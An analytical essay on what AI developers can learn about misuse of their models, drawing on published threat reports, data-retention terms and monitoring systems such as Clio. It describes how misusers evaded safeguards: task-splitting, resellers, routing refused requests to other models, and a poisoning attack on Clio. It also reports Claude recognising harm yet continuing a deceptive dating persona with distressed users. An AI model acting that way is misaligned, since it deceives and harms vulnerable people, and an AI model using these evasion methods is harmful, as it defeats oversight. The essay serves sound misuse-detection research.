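# What AI developers can know about misuse of their models

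## What would a developer have to know to say its model was misused?

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers access to it, through a chat service or an interface that lets customers' own software send requests. Developers forbid some uses in their terms. Misuse is use of a model that breaks those rules and either harms others or serves a plan to harm them. Since February 2024, several large developers have published threat reports describing misuse they found on their own services and what they did about it. The reports cover hackers, propagandists, fraudsters, surveillance agencies and weapons builders. The developers rely first on their own records for evidence, and these capture some parts of an incident well and others hardly at all.

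In an invented case, a user opens an account with a chat service and asks for fifty short posts about a mayoral election. Every post should oppose the candidate who wants to close the town's hospital, and each should sound like a different resident, such as a nurse, a retired bus driver or a student. The model writes all fifty, and the user copies the text and logs off. Perhaps fifty new social media accounts publish the posts over the next week, a few hundred residents read them, some conclude that the town is angrier than it is, and a handful vote differently.

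The developer has a record of the first few minutes. A headline such as "Foreign campaign used chatbot to sway race" would cover the whole week and combine six claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The model wrote the fifty posts | Stored prompts and outputs |
| Purpose | The user meant to pass them off as the views of real residents | Instructions in the conversation; other requests from the same account |
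| Attribution | A particular person or organisation ran the account | Sign-up, payment and network data; names the user let slip; outside research |
| Use | Someone published the posts | Matching text on social media |
| Effect | Residents changed their beliefs or their votes | Audience data, surveys, ideally a comparison group |
| Uplift | The effect would have been smaller without the model | A comparison with what the same user would have done by other means |

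Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an activity, and investigators usually state how confident they are in it. Uplift is how much more harm an actor could do with the model than without it.

### A real case of fifty posts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case in Kenya that is close to the invented one. One user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for tweets on Kenyan politics in batches of exactly fifty. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

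Anthropic had the prompts and the outputs, so it could establish from its own records that Claude produced the text. Saying Claude "wrote" it slightly overstates Claude's role, because the user often brought fifty drafts and asked Claude to refine them and make them sound human. Claude's involvement is harder to establish from a published post than from the log. Anthropic also described a group that posed as a reseller, a service that buys or steals model access and passes it on to users the developer cannot identify. The group advertised cheap access to Claude but silently sent its customers' requests to a different model. Those customers would have named Claude, in good faith, as the source of text that Claude never produced.

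The Kenyan record contains unusually direct evidence of the user's purpose, because the user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comment and not like a coordinated campaign. Without that instruction, a request for fifty posts in fifty voices could come from a teacher preparing a lesson on fake campaigns, or from a party office drafting sample wording for real supporters. The instruction shows that the user intended to deceive readers, but not why. The same user ran the same template for Kenyan retail brands under a marketing persona, with a link in every fifth post, so it is unclear whether the user cared about the election or had simply taken on another client.

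Anthropic learned less about who was responsible. It judged the operation to be domestic and "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence of government involvement and did not know who the user was. Posts that favour a government are only weak evidence of who paid for them. When Anthropic wrote that it had removed the account "and the organization behind it", it was probably referring to a customer record in its own system rather than a group it had identified, since elsewhere it counts "16 single-operator organizations" among the free accounts of one Iranian hacker.

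A developer can also know who a user is without knowing what the user intends. In its biology cases, Anthropic knew enough about several users to describe the laboratories they worked with, but it withheld the institutions' names, partly because it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

To know whether anyone used a model's output, a developer needs evidence from outside the chat service. Investigators at Anthropic write that they lose visibility into an influence operation once it is live, and from then on depend on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. In Kenya they found a cluster of fake accounts promoting the minister. They had less evidence in another case, in which a user whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude ghost-write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview of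 trends lists "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study describes delivery as the user's goal and adds that Anthropic cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The case study therefore supports the claims that Claude wrote the testimony and that the user intended it for the Council, but not the overview's claim that it was delivered.

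The effect of misuse is even harder to establish. Anthropic placed the Kenyan operation in the lowest of the six categories of the Breakout Scale, which tracks how far an influence operation's content has spread beyond its own accounts. It concluded that the operation had failed "to reach or influence any real people". That conclusion goes further than the scale supports, because an investigator who sees no replies or shares from outsiders still doesn't know what silent readers thought. OpenAI was more careful about an operation that ran an account called Focus Lens News. It rated the public posts at the low end of Category Two and said it had too little evidence to assess the covert part of the operation.

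The same gap between use and effect appears in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for posts in the voices of Americans who objected to data centres, and the posts then appeared on several platforms. OpenAI could therefore show that its model had been used. CyberScoop, a security news site, covered that campaign and a related one and found little sign of engagement outside the campaigns' own networks. It called such engagement an imperfect but important indicator of impact. Even wide engagement would leave open whether a campaign had changed public opinion. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion unsettled.

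The last thing a developer would have to know is uplift, or how much the model added to what the user could have done without it. Anthropic thought Claude mainly gave the Kenyan user volume and an appearance of authenticity, since the user had already decided on the messages. This is a sensible reading of the logs, but it isn't based on a comparison with the alternatives. The user might have hired writers or used another model. Using another model is a real possibility here, because Anthropic opened its inquiry after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's own service.

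Even when an operation has a visible effect, the model may have contributed only part of it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, a report in The Record (Antoniuk, 2026), describes how Russian operators set up a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. They used ChatGPT to create forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local staff, who seem not to have known whom they were working for. Attributing the whole operation to ChatGPT would wrongly count the staff's work as the model's.

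By the definition above, to say its model was misused, a developer must know that someone broke its rules and either had a harmful purpose or caused actual harm. The Kenyan case meets this definition based only on what was produced and why, although nobody was identified and no voter was persuaded. A developer can close an account knowing even less. For instance, Anthropic does not offer its service in China, so use from there breaks its terms whatever the user is doing. When it banned a user in China who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, it cited both this rule and its ban on weapons work, and said it could not attribute the activity to a specific entity.

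### From detection to publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators then review the activity to work out what the user was doing and how. They attribute it "where the evidence allows", ban the accounts, use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards, and share findings with governments, partners and the public when they consider it relevant.

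Much of the detection is automatic. A classifier labels a request or an output as harmful or not, and it can block an exchange immediately. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and how it escapes the immune system. Staff looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, and that hid where their requests came from. The classifier had judged a single request, and it took investigators to connect that request to an institution and then to a network of other users.

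Human investigators also decide what counts as suspicious, which is delicate when the content is political. At a public event, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang of OpenAI's investigations team said that they look for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination, and do not try to suppress legitimate debate. They use AI agents to search for patterns at scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-written social media posts and led to a self-described expert community in Israel whose operators had disguised their Russian origins. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

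Outside tips can give a developer information it cannot see on its own. OpenAI's tip started the Kenyan inquiry. In the Central African Republic case, Anthropic started with a lead from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. The project's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic could see in its logs that a Russian speaker was producing radio scripts, but it had to learn the radio station's history from someone who had studied it.

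The responses differ in how much misuse they stop. A refusal by the model stops one request. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real individuals as militants, and the user switched to anonymous sources and continued. A ban closes the accounts that the developer has linked to the threat actor, meaning the person or group behind the suspected misuse. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days of a ban. A ban also doesn't shut down finished products. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a national phone-surveillance system that runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the design work but left the deployed system running.

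Developers therefore share what they find, often as indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as a web domain or a file's fingerprint) that others can search for in their own systems. They publish last, and only a selection of what they found. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 report describes far fewer operations, which Anthropic calls the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Readers cannot estimate from such a report how common any kind of misuse is.

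### Threat reports since 2024

The practice dates from 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published linked accounts of state-affiliated hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported on covert influence operations that May. In October, with elections under way in many countries, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) covered both hacking and influence operations. In January 2025, Google published a long account of how state-backed groups had used its Gemini models.

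Developers then began publishing misuse reports regularly. OpenAI released *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) on 21 February 2025 and used the same title for its reports in June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic dates its earlier reports to March, August and November 2025. The March report covered a firm that sold influence campaigns, and the November report covered a suspected state-sponsored group whose attacks ran largely without human direction.

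Developers published reports more often in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) appeared on 10 June, and its report on the false Israeli institute on 25 August. Google published an edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), named after the Google Threat Intelligence Group, on 8 September. Anthropic's longest report so far, which The Next Web dates to 10 September, covers seven areas of harm and the period from December 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), which covers the fake research centre and invented Iranian journalists, appeared on 8 October. The newest report is Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". "Agentic" refers to AI systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves.

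That subtitle reflects a change in what developers are finding. OpenAI's October 2025 report still described people fitting AI into their existing methods. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) surveyed the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reports and likewise concluded that threat actors use language models to speed up their work and rarely for novel attacks. It also noted the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model, from July 2026. Although the techniques were still familiar, Anthropic was reporting by September that AI executed or orchestrated the operation in most of its hacking cases, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

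This matters a good deal for the six claims. In the invented case, the developer's record stops when the user copies the fifty posts, but when a model runs commands against a victim's network, the commands and replies pass through the developer's service. The log that establishes production can then also provide much of the evidence of use.

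## What can a developer see, and what is hidden from it?

A model can't answer a request without processing it, so every prompt passes in readable form through the computers of whoever runs the model. A classifier can check the prompt at that moment. Investigators usually start later, sometimes months later, and can read only what somebody has stored. How much is stored depends on how the user reached the model.

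### Access routes and retention

A consumer account with the developer's own chat app leaves the fullest record. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that users can delete a conversation at any time, and that the company removes it from storage within 30 days. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If a safety system flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A reviewer in the fourth year after the flag could therefore learn that a classifier had flagged a conversation, but not what it contained.

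Businesses more often connect their own software to the model through an interface, the API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a general limit of 30 days for storing API content, with the same longer periods for flagged material. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days by default. The developer knows less about the people sending these requests, because one business account can carry requests from thousands of its users.

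Some customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for legal duties and misuse. If a safety system flags a session, Anthropic may keep the session's content for up to two years. So the arrangement mainly removes unflagged content, which an investigator would need to put a flagged request in context. It does not remove telemetry, meaning account and technical data such as sign-up details, payment, network address and timing.

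Cloud companies also sell access to Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data and its retention terms generally apply. For Anthropic's most capable models, however, Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, whereas the ordinary API terms set a maximum. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the retained data stays with the cloud company when a customer uses Bedrock or Google Cloud.

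| Route | What the developer can read | How long the content lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer account | Prompts, outputs, telemetry | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Prompts, outputs, telemetry for the business account | Usually up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged |
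| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts, outputs, telemetry for the business account | Up to 30 days, or longer where the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Zero data retention | Content during processing only; telemetry | No copy by default; Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to 2 years |
| Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud | Depends on the cloud company's terms | The cloud company decides, except for covered models |
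| Anthropic covered models | Prompts and outputs, normally through automated review | At least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers |
| Reseller | Prompts and outputs, mixed together under the reseller's accounts | Depends on the accounts the reseller uses |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nothing | The developer has no record |

A reseller may have better records of its customers' use of a model than the developer does. Anthropic reports that resellers often save their customers' exchanges without consent, and that AI laboratories buy them as training material. Anthropic can read the requests too, but many people's requests come through one account, so it is hard to tell who asked for what.

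Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's servers, and the developer receives neither content nor telemetry from that use. Other developers can also miss part of a misuse case when a user combines their model with one run elsewhere. A researcher in China whom Anthropic linked to military institutes used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, then connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic had the record of the design work but received none of the internal model's traffic.

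### What coding agents reveal

In an ordinary chat, the user chooses what to paste in, but a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code collects much of its own material. The model writes a command, software on the user's computer runs it, and the result goes back to the model as part of the next request. The developer therefore receives every file the agent opens and every error message it has to fix, though not a copy of the whole machine. Over a long project, these files and messages add up to a detailed account of the work.

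Anthropic describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The cell ran several instances at once, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It also test-fired a guided rocket. The engineers returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed, which is how Anthropic learned of the apparent failure. In another case, Russian freelancers building a drone swarm loaded firmware onto real circuit boards during their sessions, so Anthropic could tell that the project had gone beyond simulation.

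Even so, Anthropic describes its view of the Yemeni programme as limited. The cell spread its work over many sessions to hide its purpose, and it had already built an offline simulation toolkit that ran without Claude. An agent's log also may not show whether a column of flight data came from a rocket or a simulator, because the model would process both in the same way.

How much of this the developer keeps again depends on the terms. Claude Code can run under zero data retention, and Anthropic then normally stores none of the files and commands that pass through its systems. When an organisation uses Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives it access to records of its members' activity, Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of sessions on users' machines.

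A developer can also see requests from people who never chose to use its model. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, believed Kimi was doing the work. The engineer's requests, which reached Anthropic, contained internal code and working passwords from several major companies.

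### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Developers have too many conversations for staff to read, and good reasons not to want staff reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of chats without showing analysts the chats.

Clio first uses a model to describe each conversation in a short phrase, such as its topic, leaving out personal details. Software converts the phrases into lists of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups them with a standard algorithm called k-means. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts can browse the results on a map and sort them, for example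 by how fast a group is growing.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can recover topics, though artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones and the test did not measure how well Clio finds misuse. Anthropic has used it to find misuse in practice, uncovering a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. A single request of this kind looks like routine marketing, and the pattern appeared only when Clio grouped many accounts together.

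The grouping that protects privacy also removes much of what an investigator wants. The Kenyan user who asked for tweets in batches of fifty had a single account, so Clio would probably have discarded that user's conversations or merged them with other people's under a heading like "writing social media posts about politics". Either way, the instruction that revealed the user's purpose would have been lost. The published study also left out business and API customers, so it could not describe operations run through those routes. A group of similar conversations is only a lead, so to ban the spam network, someone at Anthropic had to trace the group back to particular accounts.

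Anthropic now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights", and in August 2026 it presented a pilot in which outside researchers used the system to study how people use Claude. Anthropic hired outside testers to attack the system's privacy protections, and they could not re-identify any users. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit left out an important threat, an outsider who plants conversations in the data to make the summaries leak private information. They tried this attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real conversations. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers they were confident in were almost always right. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Annamalai and colleagues did not test the live system. Anthropic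 acknowledged the general risk and gave them feedback on how feasible the attack would be there.

*Urania* (2025) proposes a stricter design with a guarantee called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. In words, adding or removing one record barely changes what the method is likely to publish, so a reader can't infer much about that record. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees hard to apply to Clio because it produces rich written descriptions. *Urania* gets around this by having a model extract keywords and then releasing only groups and counts that satisfy the formula.

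This is a clear improvement for studying how people use AI in general, but it unavoidably makes misuse harder to find. No single conversation, even a dangerous one, can affect the published result much.

### The chikungunya research platform

The blocked grant application on the chikungunya virus led Anthropic to a hidden platform for life scientists. Anthropic could see some parts of it in detail and others hardly at all, mostly because of the routes involved.

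The scientists' requests normally went through the platform, which used a zero-data-retention service that hid their content. Anthropic writes that the blocked request "would have normally been routed through" it, which suggests that this one arrived another way. That may be why investigators could read it, or the block itself may have triggered the exception for flagged content. Either way, the discovery depended on one request that stood out from a much larger body of work that Anthropic could not read.

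The platform's developers were much easier to observe than its users. They wrote the platform with Claude's help, using reseller accounts and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel. Their sessions showed that they thought of academic researchers as customers who disliked having requests blocked, so they had added a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

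Because of this fallback, another company's model may have answered requests that Anthropic blocked, so Anthropic could not assume that a block had withheld help, as a developer normally would. Anthropic's records also could not show what the other model wrote. The operator later changed the platform to send biology prompts directly to more permissive models. After such a change, Anthropic would record fewer blocked requests even if the scientists were asking for exactly the same things.

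Anthropic banned every account it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other affected laboratories and government authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

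In the new activity, Claude helped edit written results from the chikungunya project, and Anthropic inferred from this that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. That seems reasonable, although Anthropic relied on the write-up and could not see the laboratory. The documents also described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, whereas the grant application had proposed enhancing it.

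### One operation, several models

People can also switch models by hand after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who worked on covert campaigns to harass and discredit critics of the Chinese Communist Party, in China and abroad. The user called these campaigns "cyber special operations".

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included floods of negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now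 under way.

OpenAI's records therefore contain the rejected plan and the later report, but not the roughly two weeks between them, when someone finished the preparations and launched the campaign. The user may have turned to another model or to colleagues. Other reports from the same user claimed that police teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the claim is true, there may be no outside company with logs of the missing work, because the teams ran the models on their own equipment.

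OpenAI could partly check this account against social media posts. The status report named a hashtag, and investigators found a small number of posts using it on several platforms from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign went ahead anyway.

The user's reports also covered far more than this one campaign. They mentioned 300 operators in a single province, more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI would have learned little of this from its model's direct contribution, which was mostly editing. But people have reasons to exaggerate in reports on their own operations, and OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove all of the claims. The reports also said that fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit received over 300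 shares or comments, which is harder to dismiss as boasting.

Some operators divide the work between models from the beginning. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, which produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic found that a smaller model from another provider suggested replies for paid human workers, and that an image model made the profile pictures. A provider that saw only requests for portraits would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Anthropic told the other providers what it knew, and this kind of sharing can help connect the companies' separate records if each company kept them.

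### Should developers keep more?

Anthropic introduced its 30-day minimum on 9 June 2026, together with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An espionage campaign can consist of hundreds of steps that each look like ordinary technical work, and a system can't compare those steps if it deletes each request after checking it. Similarly, requests made with stolen credentials stand out mainly when compared with the customer's usual traffic.

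Stored records also let investigators ask questions nobody thought of at the time. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. But 30 days of records is rather short for this purpose. If a journalist passes on a tip about a campaign from last spring, the unflagged API content from that campaign will usually be gone.

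That search also intruded on the privacy of people who had apparently done nothing dangerous, since most of the 35 efforts it turned up were ordinary civilian science. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security duties and with their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI's customers send it health data, financial records and unpublished research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports similar objections. Many of Anthropic's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and adding another company that stores their data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Deleting records also keeps them from being stolen or subpoenaed later.

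Anthropic tried to address part of this concern with access controls. By default, its staff can't read conversations kept under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. But a customer whose rules forbid outside storage still can't use the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed another approach, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's rule. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity but does not see the text.

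Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can likewise keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. In late November, Anthropic still listed 30-day data retention as the default for Mythos and Fable 5.1, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers until the new system is ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treated the new system as a reversal under pressure from business customers, but its headline overstates the change.

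Both designs detect more than a system that checks each request separately, but the developer learns less than it would from a stored log. OpenAI could close an account knowing only a category and a severity, but it could not have written its study of the "cyber special operations" from that information. It would also need the customer's cooperation to find out whether an alert was false.

Whether that is good enough depends on the customer. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know and has staff to investigate, so alerting the bank makes sense. The operator of the chikungunya platform was hiding the work, so an alert would have warned them. Both companies can still respond in some ways. Anthropic continues to run its classifiers on all traffic and can withdraw the zero-retention option from customers who misuse it. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can end zero retention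 for a particular customer on particular models and let staff read flagged content. Its terms require it to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to move to another model.

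## Can a harmful purpose be read from a user's requests?

Even a complete log of a user's requests only sometimes shows why the user made them. The Kenyan user happened to tell Claude that the posts should look spontaneous. Most users explain less, and many harmful projects consist of requests that honest people also often make.

### The context argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, argued that a model usually can't detect whether a request is harmful, because what makes it harmful lies outside the request. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may simply remind the recipient of an urgent deadline at work. The danger is in the web page or file, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. To avoid ever helping with phishing, a model would therefore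 have to refuse to write emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

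Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then corrected themselves, because a model can't know whether the subject consented. A developer that wants to prevent such images therefore has to block all intimate imagery. They think this is worth doing, since a ban on nudes hinders honest users much less than a ban on emails would.

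So a model can sometimes refuse usefully without knowing anyone's purpose. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions differ less than the papers' titles suggest.

In a footnote to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is easier to judge an account after the fact than a request as it arrives. An investigator may have hundreds of requests from the account to read, and may also have seen the resulting attack. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a purpose that is invisible in one request may be obvious from the whole account. Five cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report show how far this holds.

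### A procurement manager in Moscow

A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look up suppliers, write requests for price quotes and draft tender documents. The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand wafers for space solar cells and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic calls the user's requests "individually mundane", and purchasing departments routinely make similar ones.

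The same account contained briefings for the manager's director. They listed the applicable European trade controls, explained that these controls blocked direct supply, and described buying through a third country as a way around them. An investigator who read only the quote requests would have found a buyer working for an unnamed research organisation, and would have missed the purpose that the buyer stated in the briefings.

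The context argument therefore holds for individual requests, but not for all of an account's requests taken together. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people with harmful plans will hide the incriminating part. The manager could have done so, but then Claude couldn't have helped with one part of the job, explaining the scheme to the boss. Users who give a model whole jobs will probably reveal more of the context too.

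The briefings did not establish who would use the goods. The manager cited contracts with the Russian government or defence industry for some orders, but Anthropic could not confirm any such customer for others. The manager claimed that the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. A plan to evade trade controls makes this claim harder to trust, but doesn't disprove it.

### The dating apps

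In the dating-app network, each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. In the system prompt (standing instructions that an app's operator sends along with the user's messages), the studio told Claude to play a person, never disclose that it was automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. The operator of a legitimate companion app might also tell a model to stay in character, but the app's users would know they were talking to software. This studio advertised its service as fully human, but the advertising did not appear in the exchanges.

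Anthropic's statement that the deception and the money-making "were not visible from inside any exchange" is slightly too strong, because Claude identified the harm in its reasoning in a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. It continued in character anyway, including in some exchanges where a user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

The studio's other work was much more revealing. It had used Claude to build the apps as well as to run the personas. The software invented likes and visitors, hid some features from app-store reviewers, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, which an honest companion app has no reason to do. Investigators found more than 4,700 personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, but they couldn't tell from these counts how many of those people believed they were talking to a human.

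### Viruses, venoms and toxins

Purpose is harder to judge in the biology cases. In one, a user had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, the experimental design, the doses and the statistics, for research on orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicants wanted to find viral genes that shut down one of the body's defences, and to confirm that a virus without such a gene causes less disease in mice.

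This is dual-use research, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A scientist who knows which gene protects the virus can delete that gene to make the virus safer, or preserve it, strengthen it or move it into another virus. Anthropic considered the knowledge equally useful for either aim. Its classifiers did not block the application, which explicitly focused on weakening the virus.

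Reading the whole account helped much less here than in Moscow. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who treated the account as one person would have blamed the scientist who wrote the grant for other customers' requests. The reseller had also registered with a random email address and shared proxies with a banned group of accounts, but those facts are better evidence about the reseller than about the scientist. The remaining evidence was an hour of work, a link to a state-associated laboratory and the use of a reseller. Using a reseller is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because scientists in a country where Anthropic offers no service would need a similar workaround for harmless tasks such as writing a lecture.

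In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic could follow each researcher's work more closely. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and then software to generate improved versions. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis, and some of the underlying toxins are under export controls. The other researcher used computers to redesign a range of toxins for a national research programme, also with mostly therapeutic aims.

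A single request from either project would have looked like drug research. Across the accounts, Anthropic found state support, an awareness of dual-use risks and an instruction to keep quarterly progress reports vague about the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins. The instruction is the most suspicious of these, but a scientist might want vague reports to protect unpublished results or comply with secrecy rules. Citing papers on dual-use risks is weaker evidence, because a conscientious scientist would cite them too.

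Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from places where the company offers no service. It concluded that it could not reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. The New York Times headline "Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons" goes further than this evidence, though the article reports that Anthropic was uncertain about the researchers' aims. Most of the toxin work went unblocked until the bans, because Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons.

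Scientists may not know the harmful purpose of their own work, so an investigator may not be able to infer it from their logged requests. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, and some learned the real aim only after a promotion into an inner circle. If a researcher who didn't know the aim had used Claude, they would have stated their purpose sincerely, and even an investigator who knew exactly what they believed would have been wrong about the programme.

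### Is open malice a sign of an amateur?

In its discussion of dual-use biology, Anthropic says that overt malice is often evidence that an actor "is not all that sophisticated". It reasons that capable people know developers look for misuse, so they describe their work in ways that sound beneficial.

An Iranian hacker's use of Claude partly supports this. Claude refused nine out of ten of the hacker's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the hacker split the work into smaller tasks that showed less of the purpose. A system that looks for stated intent will therefore tend to catch careless people. If developers rely heavily on such a system, the misuse they know about will be clumsier than misuse in general.

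But "sophisticated" can mean skilled or secretive, and many skilled people are not secretive. Anthropic also describes a local Chinese state security bureau that used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad. Its staff wrote a manual that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The Moscow manager was just as open about evading trade controls. These people were writing for colleagues who approved of the work, and they probably did not expect anyone at Anthropic to read what they wrote. Developers who look for stated intent can therefore expose state institutions as well as amateurs.

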